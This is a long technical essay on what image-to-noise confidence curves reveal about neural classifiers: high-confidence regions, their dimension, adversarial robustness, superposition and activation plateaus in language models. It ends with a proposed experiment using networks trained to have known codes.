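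Testing the same direction on several pictures can show whether a peak comes from a stored example or from a sum of separate contributions, which can look identical on one picture. The curves for negatively curved directions have the kind of peak that the interpolation test associates with a local response, but their shape was almost the same for most pictures and only their height shifted. A radial-basis unit's bell curve is lower on lines that pass farther from its centre, so a stored example should give a flatter peak for pictures unlike it. A curve that keeps its shape and moves up or down fits a sum of separate contributions better.

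Jetley and colleagues also tested the networks on pictures that kept only their components along selected directions. Relatively few of the most curved directions were often enough for the networks to reach most of their accuracy, while the flattest directions contributed little. Common adversarial perturbations also lay mainly in the curved directions. The researchers concluded that networks are vulnerable along the same directions they use to classify.

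Long plateaus on the way to noise may also occur because most of the change along the line is in directions the network ignores. If a network's decisions depend on 100 of 3,072 directions, for example, only about 3 per cent of white noise's variance lies in them. Such a plateau is compatible with a distributed response, but it doesn't show that many pixels contribute to the score.

### Random slices of growing dimension

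*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) used random slices to measure high-confidence regions. Each region contains all the inputs that a classifier assigns to a particular class with confidence above a chosen threshold, usually 50 per cent in this paper.

Two lines usually meet on a sheet of paper but miss each other in a room. In general, two flat spaces in D dimensions usually meet only if their dimensions add up to at least D. Fort and colleagues started from a training picture of a different class, drew a random slice through it and searched the slice for an image of the target class. They repeated this with slices of higher and higher dimension. If the search starts to succeed with slices of dimension k, the target class's region has an effective dimension of D − k.

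On CIFAR-10, all ten regions of a standard network had effective dimensions above 3,000, so slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to find every class. A line has only one dimension, so it would usually miss a region that takes, say, 20 dimensions to find. The interpolation test starts inside the region of the image's own class, so it doesn't have to find that region. But it reveals little about where the other classes are, and it can't show that the original class is absent elsewhere.

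For a solid region, effective dimension measures how large the region looks from the starting point. It is the square of the Gaussian width of the region's outline on a sphere around that point. The Gaussian width is roughly √D times the set's average extent in a random direction. A solid ball whose radius is half its distance from the starting point has an effective dimension of about D/4, although it extends in all D directions. A half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has an effective dimension of almost D at any distance.

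Fort and colleagues found higher effective dimensions in wider networks and in networks trained on more data. Training on shuffled labels and averaging the outputs of several networks both lowered the effective dimension. Higher-dimensional regions were also associated with better tolerance of Gaussian noise and 15 other kinds of image corruption.

### Paths of steady confidence

Chosen lines can stay inside a region where random ones might leave it. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, mentioned earlier for lines that collapse just past their endpoints, also explains how to find those endpoints. The algorithm starts at a source picture and repeats three steps:

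1. Find the direction towards a target picture of another class.
2. Remove the part of it that lies along the gradient, and take a small step in what remains.
3. Add a small correction that raises confidence in the source's class.

The procedure stops if confidence falls too far. The gradient takes up only one of the d directions, so removing it leaves d − 1 directions in which the score is steady over short distances.

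The path may curve, but confidence usually also stays high along the straight line from the source to the path's end. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* reports the results below for about 1,000 large photographs with five targets each. The difference from the target is the root-mean-square difference per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is the average confidence over triangles with a source and two endpoints as corners.

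| Network | Difference from the target | Confidence at the source | Average on the lines | Average in the triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Adversarially trained networks have learned from perturbed pictures with their correct labels, and DeiT-S is a vision transformer.

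In one example, a ResNet-50 kept classifying an image as a goose while the image changed into what people would see as a Scottish terrier. With 150,528 pixel values, a difference of 0.008 in each puts the endpoint about 3 units from the real photograph of the target. Two unrelated photographs with a standard deviation of 0.2 are about 110 units apart, so the lines from the goose to the endpoint and to the real photograph differ in direction by less than 2 degrees. Confidence in "goose" stays near 1 along the line to the endpoint, but has to fall along the line to the real photograph if the network recognises the terrier.

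The triangles cover the space between these lines. In the ordinary ResNet-50, confidence averaged 0.96 on the lines but only 0.56 over the triangles, so the high-confidence region resembles a star with the source image at its centre. In the adversarially trained version, the region fills much more of the space between the star's arms. An experimenter who measured only along the lines would overestimate the size of the ordinary network's region.

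Confidence does not always stay high along the line between two confidently classified inputs. In the same work, lines connected pictures of one class with adversarial images that a ResNet-50 assigned to that class. Median confidence was high at both ends but dropped almost to zero in between. High confidence at both α = 0 and α = 1 is therefore not evidence of a plateau.

### The dimension of high-confidence regions

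*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) provides the most extensive measurements of these regions, which it calls perceptual manifolds. For most networks, it sets the threshold at a confidence of 0.9. To sample a region, a program starts with a noise image and, as in the search described earlier for CLIP, changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the probability of the class, clipping them to the valid range. When confidence passes the threshold, the program keeps the image and starts again from new noise.

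The experimenters estimated the dimension of up to a million such images in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the images along their main directions:

participation ratio = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²).

The participation ratio is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of their squares. It equals D if the images vary equally in all D directions and 1 if they vary in only one. Variances of 4, 4 and 1 give 81/33, or about 2.5.

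The nearest-neighbour estimate compares each image's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In a space of dimension k, the chance that the second distance is more than μ times the first is μ to the power −k. The chance that the second distance is more than 1 per cent larger is therefore 82 per cent in 20 dimensions but 0.7 per cent in 500. The number of images needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with k, so the high estimates of k are lower bounds.

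| Classifier and images | Participation ratio, region | Participation ratio, natural images | Nearest neighbours, region | Nearest neighbours, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" (3,072 values) | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| ResNet-50, large photographs (150,528 values) | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |
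| CLIP, large photographs (150,528 values) | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

For CLIP, the threshold was the similarity of 0.6 mentioned earlier. A prompt of random letters gave about the same dimensions as a meaningful prompt.

The experimenters then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of adversarial robustness. More robust networks had regions of lower dimension, down to a participation ratio of about 250 and a nearest-neighbour estimate of about 150. Most sampled images looked like noise. A few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, and these came from regions with participation ratios between 80 and about 300. Experiments with large photographs showed the same relation between robustness and dimension.

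The distance from the starting noise to the sampled image followed the same pattern. The squared distance was about 600 for the regions of lowest dimension and close to zero for those of highest dimension. Two random noise images have an average squared distance of 512. Starting from photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances and nearly the same ranking of networks.

The proposed explanation is that a region with more dimensions fills more of input space, so every image is closer to it, including images of other classes. A simplified model supports this. For a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position among D pixel values, the expected squared distance from a noise image is about

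(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius and the last term is zero if R exceeds √(d/6). With the radii they chose, raising d from near zero to 3,072 reduces the squared distance from about 500 to 50.

### What sampling from noise leaves open

The highest dimension estimates may reflect the starting noise more than the regions. For N images of unaltered noise with D pixel values each, the participation ratio is about D/(1 + D/N). A million images would give 3,063 for 3,072 pixel values and about 131,000 for 150,528, close to the values for the ordinary networks. A rough calculation for nearest neighbours gives between 450 and 500. If the program barely has to change the noise before confidence passes the threshold, the sampled images will have nearly the same dimension as the noise. The short distances are then more informative, because they show that nearly every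 noise image has a confidently classified image close by.

A high participation ratio also does not distinguish local from distributed responses. If a classifier has one radial-basis unit centred on a stored picture, its high-confidence region is a ball around that picture. From each noise image, the gradient points straight towards the centre, and the program stops at the ball's surface. The sampled images surround the centre in all directions, so their participation ratio is close to 3,072, even though the classifier has stored only one example.

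The distance from the noise to a confident response helps distinguish a local response from a distributed one. In the narrow radial example given earlier, confidence falls below 0.9 about 5.6 units from the picture, on a line 19.5 units long. The program would have to move the noise about 14 units to reach the ball where confidence is at least 0.9, a squared distance of nearly 200. For the ordinary networks, the squared distance was close to zero, which is evidence against a response limited to small areas around stored photographs.

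Gradient ascent has other limits as a sampling method. It stops just inside a region, so the images come from near the region's edge, and it may never reach parts that are hard to get to from noise. The program failed for one class in each of two networks, and the experimenters left out networks with masked gradients. The distances are upper bounds, since a different route might be shorter.

The link between low dimension and adversarial robustness seems to conflict with a 2022 study by Fort and colleagues, which linked high dimension to tolerance of noise and other corruptions. The two studies share authors but used different thresholds, networks and estimates of dimension. The 2022 study searched random slices from photographs, and its comparisons did not focus on adversarially trained networks. The two trends could both be correct if better training enlarges the regions in ordinary networks,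 while adversarial training removes the parts near noise and other classes.

### How a region of nearly full dimension can end on a line

A region's dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move inside it, not how far one can move. A solid cube has three dimensions but ends at its faces. A two-class linear classifier assigns each class a half-space, which has the full 3,072 dimensions, yet a line towards the boundary leaves the half-space at a single point. If the logits are large, confidence falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within a very short distance of that point.

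A region can also be thin in a few directions and wide in all the others. Suppose an image keeps its class as long as its component along one direction changes by less than 0.1, and the other 3,071 directions don't matter. Uniform noise added to the image has a component of typical size 0.29α along the thin direction, so half of the lines have left the region by α = 0.51. With 12 thin directions, half have left by α = 0.18, even though the other 3,060 directions still don't matter. An early drop on the response curve therefore doesn't show that the region is small overall.

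### What many lines can estimate

Lines to many noise patterns give a good estimate of how far a region typically extends around a picture. With 1,000 lines, the share of lines on which the class stays the same up to a given α has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. The median distance to the first class change is just as easy to estimate. The mean distance is a poor choice because it is infinite for a flat boundary, where lines almost parallel to the boundary travel so far before reaching it that they dominate the average.

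If the boundary is flat, the median distance to it along random lines also gives r, the distance in the worst direction, where the boundary is nearest. If noise is added to an unfaded picture and each line is followed both ways, the median is about 1.48 × √d × r, where d is the number of pixel values. With 3,072 pixel values, a median of 16.4 units would put the nearest boundary 0.2 units away. But this calculation fails if the boundary bends, and testing random lines alone can't rule that out.

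Random lines are also very unlikely to follow a narrow arm or point directly at a nearby boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, only about 3 in 100 million have an overlap greater than 0.1 in absolute value with any given direction. Testing more noise patterns reduces the statistical error in the median but hardly improves the chance of finding such directions. A search that follows the gradient can find a nearby boundary in a few steps.

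An extreme example is the many-dimensional version of an octahedron, the shape made of two square pyramids joined at their bases. In 3,072 dimensions it has 6,144 corners. If each corner is one unit from the centre, a random line from the centre typically leaves the shape after only 0.023 units. That distance would be nearly the same for thousands of such lines, and none would be likely to come near a corner.

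## Whether the curve reveals how hidden units encode a class

A classifier's confidence curve cannot show how its hidden units encode a class, because networks that encode classes very differently can give the same output for every input. Measuring confidence at every point of input space, instead of along a few thousand lines, would not change this.

### Two counterexamples and a rotation

The mismatch between response and code described earlier also appears in response curves. The two networks below each have one layer of ReLUs and classify 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures as cat or not cat. The interpolation runs from a cat photograph x, whose values again average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, to uniform noise.

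The first network has two hidden units for every pixel value vᵢ. One outputs how much brighter the value is than in x, and the other how much darker. Their sum is the absolute difference, and the margin of "cat" over "not cat" is

margin = 10 − 0.045 × (|v₁ − x₁| + … + |v₃₀₇₂ − x₃₀₇₂|).

Uniform noise differs from x by 0.29 per value on average, or 891 in total, so the margin along the line from x to the noise is about 10 − 40α. Confidence drops below 90 per cent at α = 0.20 and below 10 per cent at 0.30, so the curve has a narrow peak. But none of the 6,144 hidden units encodes "cat". Each responds to a single pixel value, all are inactive at x, and removing any one changes the margin by at most 0.045.

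The second network has a single hidden unit, which compares the input with the photograph:

h = r((x − g)·(v − g) / |x − g|²), margin = 20h − 2.

Here r is the ReLU function, g is mid-grey and |x − g| is the photograph's distance from grey, 11.1 units. The unit's output h is 1 at the photograph and 0 at grey. White noise changes h by about 0.03, so h is close to 1 − α on the mixing line and the margin is about 18 − 20α. Confidence stays above 90 per cent until α = 0.79. The network predicts "cat" for every input with h above 0.1, and these inputs form a half-space. Without this unit, it would never predict "cat".

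Treating a narrow peak as the sign of a local code would misclassify both networks. Extending the line past the image would not help, because the first network's margin falls on both sides of x and the second's keeps rising.

These two networks compute different functions. It is also possible to change a network's code without changing its function. Let h now be the list of activities in a hidden layer, W the weights of the next layer, R a rotation and Rᵀ the rotation that undoes it. Replace h with h′ = Rh and W with W′ = WRᵀ. Then

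W′h′ = WRᵀRh = Wh.

For each input, the next layer receives exactly the same values as before, so every response curve is identical, whatever the noise, the path or the number of lines. The way the hidden units encode a class can still change completely. If one unit out of 500 was active for "cat", a random rotation spreads its activity over all 500, and each typically carries about 4 per cent of the original value.

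The rotation has to come after the ReLU, because a ReLU acts on each unit separately and rotating its inputs would change the result. In a ReLU network, the rotated units form an extra layer, and the original units still exist in the layer before it. A layer without a nonlinearity can absorb the rotation into its own weights, so the network no longer contains the original units.

A curve can therefore be evidence about the code only if training tends to produce certain codes together with certain curves.

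### One exponent that changes the code and the response

The best evidence for such a tendency comes from a model in which a single number changes both. In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, Krotov and Hopfield (2017) trained networks on handwritten digits with 784 inputs, 2,000 hidden units called memories, and ten outputs. Each memory is a list of weights, one for each pixel and one for each class. To score a class, the network measures how well each memory matches the image with that class switched on and with it switched off. It raises positive matches to the power n and sets negative ones to zero, then subtracts the "off" value from the "on" value for each memory and adds up the results. A final function maps the total to a value between −1 and 1.

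The exponent n determines how many memories influence the result. If one memory matches an image 10 per cent less well than another, its contribution is 81 per cent as large when n = 2, but only 4 per cent as large when n = 30. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the best-matching memories when n is high.

Krotov and Hopfield found that at n = 2 and n = 3 the memories were features, each useful for recognising several digits. At n = 20 and n = 30, most memories had each specialised in one prototype, a constructed digit rather than a copy of a training image. Test accuracy hardly changed across these values of n.

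To compare the responses, they started from Gaussian noise and adjusted the pixels until a network assigned the image to a chosen class. They made 1,000 such images with each network and ran all four networks on them. The images made with the n = 2 network looked like speckled noise, and the last column of the table gives the average confidence on them.

| Exponent n | Memories | Test error | Confidence on noise-like images from n = 2 |
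|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | features | 1.51% | 98.5% |
| 3 | features | 1.44% | high |
| 20 | prototypes | 1.61% | about 10% |
| 30 | prototypes | 1.80% | about 10% |

With ten classes, 10 per cent means that the network treats all classes as equally likely. The images made with n = 20 and n = 30 looked like plausible digits.

Adversarial images gave a similar result. Krotov and Hopfield moved each of the 10,000 test digits just across a network's decision boundary, towards the class it scored second highest. The n = 30 network still correctly classified 97 per cent of the images made with the two low-n networks. Images moved across its own boundary looked like two digits merged, or one digit with a faint second digit over it.

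They did not interpolate to noise, but the formula suggests the likely result. Pixel values in this model run from −1 to 1, so noise centred on mid-grey has a match close to zero with a typical memory. As noise is added, the best memory's match therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − α, and its contribution to the total shrinks as (1 − α)ⁿ. At α = 0.3 this leaves 49 per cent of the contribution for n = 2 and about 0.002 per cent for n = 30. The total should therefore have a much narrower peak in the prototype network (n = 30), although the squeezing function could hide part of the difference. In this family of networks, an experimenter who saw a narrow peak in the total could reasonably guess that the hidden units were prototypes.

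The guess would be much less reliable for other networks. When Krotov and Hopfield replaced the ReLUs of ordinary networks with higher powers, the networks became harder to fool. They were still easier to fool than dense associative memories, so other parts of the training method matter too.

Krotov and Hopfield's network has only one hidden layer, which compares the memories directly with pixels. For a prototype in a late layer of a deep network, or a radial-basis unit in the last layer, the curve also depends on the features that earlier layers compute. Krotov and Hopfield left convolutional networks for later work.

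The exponent changes the units' formula, which is enough by itself to narrow the response. The memories' contributions are simply added together, so a designer could rotate them into 2,000 new units that each mix many prototypes without changing the responses to noise or adversarial images.

### What direct measurements of hidden units have found

The curve would reveal little about how hidden units encode a class if training usually produced the same kind of code. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* tested whether it does, using artificial data. Each input was a list of 500 zeros and ones and belonged to one of ten classes. Each class had its own block of 50 positions, all filled with ones, and the other positions were random. A hidden unit counted as a local code if its activities for one class were all above or all below its activities for every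 other input, with a gap of more than 0.05.

Every network solved the task perfectly, but the number of local codes varied with the details of training. Usually between 0 and 10 per cent of a network's hidden units were local codes. Dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step, raised the average number of local codes from 18 to 35 when the share was 70 per cent, and to 74 when it was 90 per cent. A more usual share of 20 per cent lowered the average slightly, from 18 to 16. Randomly deleting 1s from a class's block also reduced the number, and local codes disappeared at a deletion rate of about 40 per cent.

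The number of local codes also fell drastically when the output layer had one unit per class instead of a 50-bit pattern. Image classifiers almost always have one output per class, which suggests that local codes should be rare in their last hidden layers. This result may not carry over to photographs, though, because the artificial inputs had a built-in shortcut that photographs lack.

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) looked for object detectors in real image classifiers. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and examined more than 5,000 units in its last three hidden layers. Earlier studies had disagreed about object detectors, partly because they used different measures of selectivity.

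One of these measures, precision, is the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that belong to a single class. It doesn't measure how the unit responds to the rest of that class. Each class has about 720 photographs, so a unit could respond strongly to 60 of them, fail to respond to the other 660 and still have a precision of 1.

Another measure compares average activities:

selectivity = (average for the class − average for the rest) / (average for the class + average for the rest).

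Suppose a unit outputs 10 for a tenth of all lighthouses and for 1 per cent of other images, and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1 for lighthouses and 0.1 for other images, so its selectivity is 0.82. But it would respond to 72 lighthouses and about 7,200 other images, which makes it useless as a lighthouse detector.

Gale and colleagues found that both measures gave misleadingly high values. The most selective units in AlexNet missed many members of their class, responded to many images outside it, or both. The same was true of units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier work had labelled object detectors. Gale and colleagues concluded that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

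GoogLeNet's confidence typically stays level as a photograph fades, which resembles a plateau. But its accuracy drops by more than half when moderate noise is added, which resembles a narrow peak. Both results come from the same design of network, so a difference in how hidden units encode a class is unlikely to explain the contrast.

*Local vs distributed representations* compared how easily people understand local and distributed codes. The experimenters chose 80 units from a ResNet-50. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used an algorithm to find directions in the layer's activity that accounted for those responses. Each direction combines many units. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or direction and nine that did not, then chose which of two further images belonged with the first nine.

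Across 15,720 responses from 560 participants, the combined directions were easier to interpret than the single units, especially in the deepest layers. Setting the activity along a direction to zero also lowered the logit more than silencing a unit did. This is good evidence that useful information in a ResNet-50 is spread over several units.

### When features share units

A layer can represent more features than it has units through superposition, in which each feature is a direction in the layer's activity and the directions are not at right angles. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, in proportion to the overlap between their directions. Two studies from 2025 attribute adversarial examples to this interference, which would link how hidden units encode features to how the network responds to changes in its input.

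Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When features were rarer in the training data, the networks packed more of them into the same units and were easier to disrupt with a small, deliberately chosen perturbation. Adversarial training reduced this packing, and ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features as adversarially trained ones.

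The relation between superposition and vulnerability had exceptions. Vulnerability dipped where networks arranged features in opposite pairs, and some adversarially trained networks were more robust than expected from their amount of superposition.

Gorton and Lewis then examined ResNet-18 image classifiers with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially robust classifiers more accurately than that of standard ones. Adversarial images activated 1.1 times as many features as ordinary images after the first layer, and two to four times as many after the third block. Both results fit the theory, but the measurements are indirect. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in a real classifier, so they could not say how much of its vulnerability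 superposition causes.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made a more exact prediction in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained two-layer linear networks with fewer hidden units than classes to identify the class with the most evidence in the input. They then used the directions that a network assigned to the classes to calculate the perturbation that should fool it most efficiently. Perturbations found by a standard search closely matched this calculation, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two units and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 units. They also found signs of the same structure in vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, so a classifier can be easy to fool even if its features do not share units.

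The interpolation test detects this interference poorly, because small random effects mostly cancel across features, as they do across pixels. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.01, changing each by one unit with a random sign typically moves the target by 0.1, while an attacker who chooses all the signs can move it by 1. A response curve could therefore stay flat all the way to noise whether the network has heavy superposition or none.

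Rotating the hidden layer preserves the angles between features, so it also preserves the interference and the vulnerability. A rotation can also align any one feature with a single unit. Interference therefore depends on how much features overlap, which is a different property from whether a particular class has its own unit.

### Running the test inside a network

An experimenter with access to the hidden layers can examine the code directly by recording the logits and each hidden unit's activity at every blend of image and noise. The experimenter looks for units whose activity falls when the classifier stops predicting the class, and checks that this happens across many images and noise patterns. The experimenter then silences those units on the unblended image (α = 0). If silencing one unit, or a few that behave alike, removes confidence in that class and no other, the code is close to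 local. If confidence declines gradually as more units are silenced, the code is distributed.

The code should be measured near the original image, because noise can change it. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on a transformer's responses to ordinary images and text, then disturbed the inputs, in the case of text by shuffling single words or blocks of up to 30 words. The number of active features in the middle layers rose sharply. A code that looks more distributed towards α = 1 may therefore reflect the noise rather than how the network encodes the class.

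The other method draws the line between two hidden activities instead of between two images. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, did this in language models with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. They ran two prompts, A and B, and recorded the activity after the first layer at the last word of each. They then replaced A's activity with a blend of the two, ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final activity had moved:

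d(α) = |F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))|,

where F stands for the remaining layers and α takes 50 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". The output hardly changed at first, jumped in the middle and then hardly changed again. Pairs with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", gave almost straight lines, as did networks with random weights. In 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps became steeper with more training and in larger models. Janiak and colleagues measured the steepest slope on each curve separately, which avoids the blurring that comes from averaging curves.

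Similar curves also appeared in several other families of language models, but not in Google's Gemma. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) had earlier found such plateaus in GPT-2, in *Interim research report*. They also reported that a step towards another real activation changed the output more than a step in a random direction, but they later became less confident in this result because of problems with the baseline.

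The starting point matters as well as the direction. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder features and found no plateaus around them like those around real activations. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) proposed a general explanation of where plateaus arise and traced them mainly to the feedforward layers, which process each word separately.

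Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, replaced the straight line with a circle around the origin. Far out on a straight line, activations became so large that the layers barely changed them. On a circle their length stays constant, much as contrast does on the constant-variance path between a picture and noise. In four language models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the researchers measured how fast the output moved as the input went round the circle.

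The output changed slowly near real activities and fastest about 90 degrees away. Two real activities were usually separated by a barrier, a stretch where the output changed quickly. Artificial activities with the same average and the same correlations between units also lay in regions where the output changed slowly, but two of them typically shared one region with no barrier between them. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score of at least 0.94 in every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

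Finlayson and colleagues also used the regions to change what a model wrote. Adding a fixed vector to a model's activity can make it continue English text in Chinese. On text from a new source, a carefully tuned fixed vector produced Chinese characters 74.8 per cent of the time. Adjusting the vector's length for each word, so that the activity landed in the middle of the neighbouring slow region, raised this to 77.9 per cent. The gain is small, but it is evidence that the regions affect the output.

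These plateaus don't show whether the code is local or distributed. A model that works well has to give similar outputs for small variations of the same input and different outputs for different inputs, and this alone favours flat stretches separated by transitions. Rotating the activities and undoing the rotation in the later layers would also leave the distance d(α) unchanged.

The behaviour of individual units along the line is more informative than the curve. Janiak and colleagues counted how many gates, units that control how much of another signal passes through, changed sign in the last layer of one model between two dissimilar prompts. The output typically jumped once, but hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign. This fits a distributed code better than a local one, although there could still be a dedicated unit among the thousands, which only silencing them could reveal.

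### An experiment with known codes

No published study appears to have trained networks with known codes and compared their curves from image to noise. Such an experiment would need networks in which the type of code and the type of response vary independently.

Each network could have a first layer of either radial-basis units or ReLUs that computes features, a second layer of 50 units that holds the code, and ten outputs. During training, a penalty pushes the second layer's activity towards a target pattern for the correct class. In a local code, each class has five units of its own. In a distributed code, each class has a random set of 25 units, most of which it shares with other classes.

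The distance between classes' target patterns should also be the same on average for the local and distributed codes, because classes whose patterns are farther apart may get larger margins. Two local patterns differ in ten units and two distributed patterns differ in about 25, so multiplying the distributed targets by √(10/25), or about 0.63, makes the average distances equal.

| First layer | Code | Curve if it depends on the response | Curve if it depends on the code |
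|---|---|---|---|
| Radial-basis | local | narrow | narrow |
| Radial-basis | distributed | narrow | wide |
| ReLU | local | wide | narrow |
| ReLU | distributed | wide | wide |

The artificial data from the 2018 study of local codes would be a good start, because the experimenter knows exactly what the members of a class have in common. Random bits with the same proportion of ones can serve as noise. Tests on digits and small photographs could follow. Giving the second layer fewer units than there are classes, as Stevinson and colleagues did, would add networks whose features must share units.

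Before drawing any curves, the experimenter has to use hit rates, false alarms and the effect of silencing units to check that training produced the intended codes. The experimenter can also rotate the second layer of a trained network and undo the rotation in the output weights. The curves from before and after the rotation should match except for rounding errors, and any larger difference means the program has a mistake.

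Everything else about training has to stay the same. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found that the training method affected the distance and curvature of boundaries much more than the network's design or accuracy did. Noise in the training data is a particular risk, because networks that learned the same task with noisier inputs changed their output more gradually near the boundary between classes (*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, 2025). Heavy dropout would also be a bad way to produce the local codes, since the dropout itself could cause any difference in the curves. Multiplying each network's logits by a constant, so that all the networks have the same average margin on test pictures, removes differences in scale.

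The sample size should be the number of networks, not the number of lines, because even a thousand lines through one network don't show how much another network with the same code would differ. With 20 networks of each kind, the experiment would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations between two kinds, where the standard deviation is measured across networks of the same kind.

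The experimenter could then fit a simple rule that predicts the code from the curve, and test it on new networks trained by a different method. With equal numbers of local and distributed codes, guessing would be right half the time. If the rule works on the original networks but does no better than guessing on the new ones, it depends on something specific to the first training method and can't identify the code of an unfamiliar classifier.
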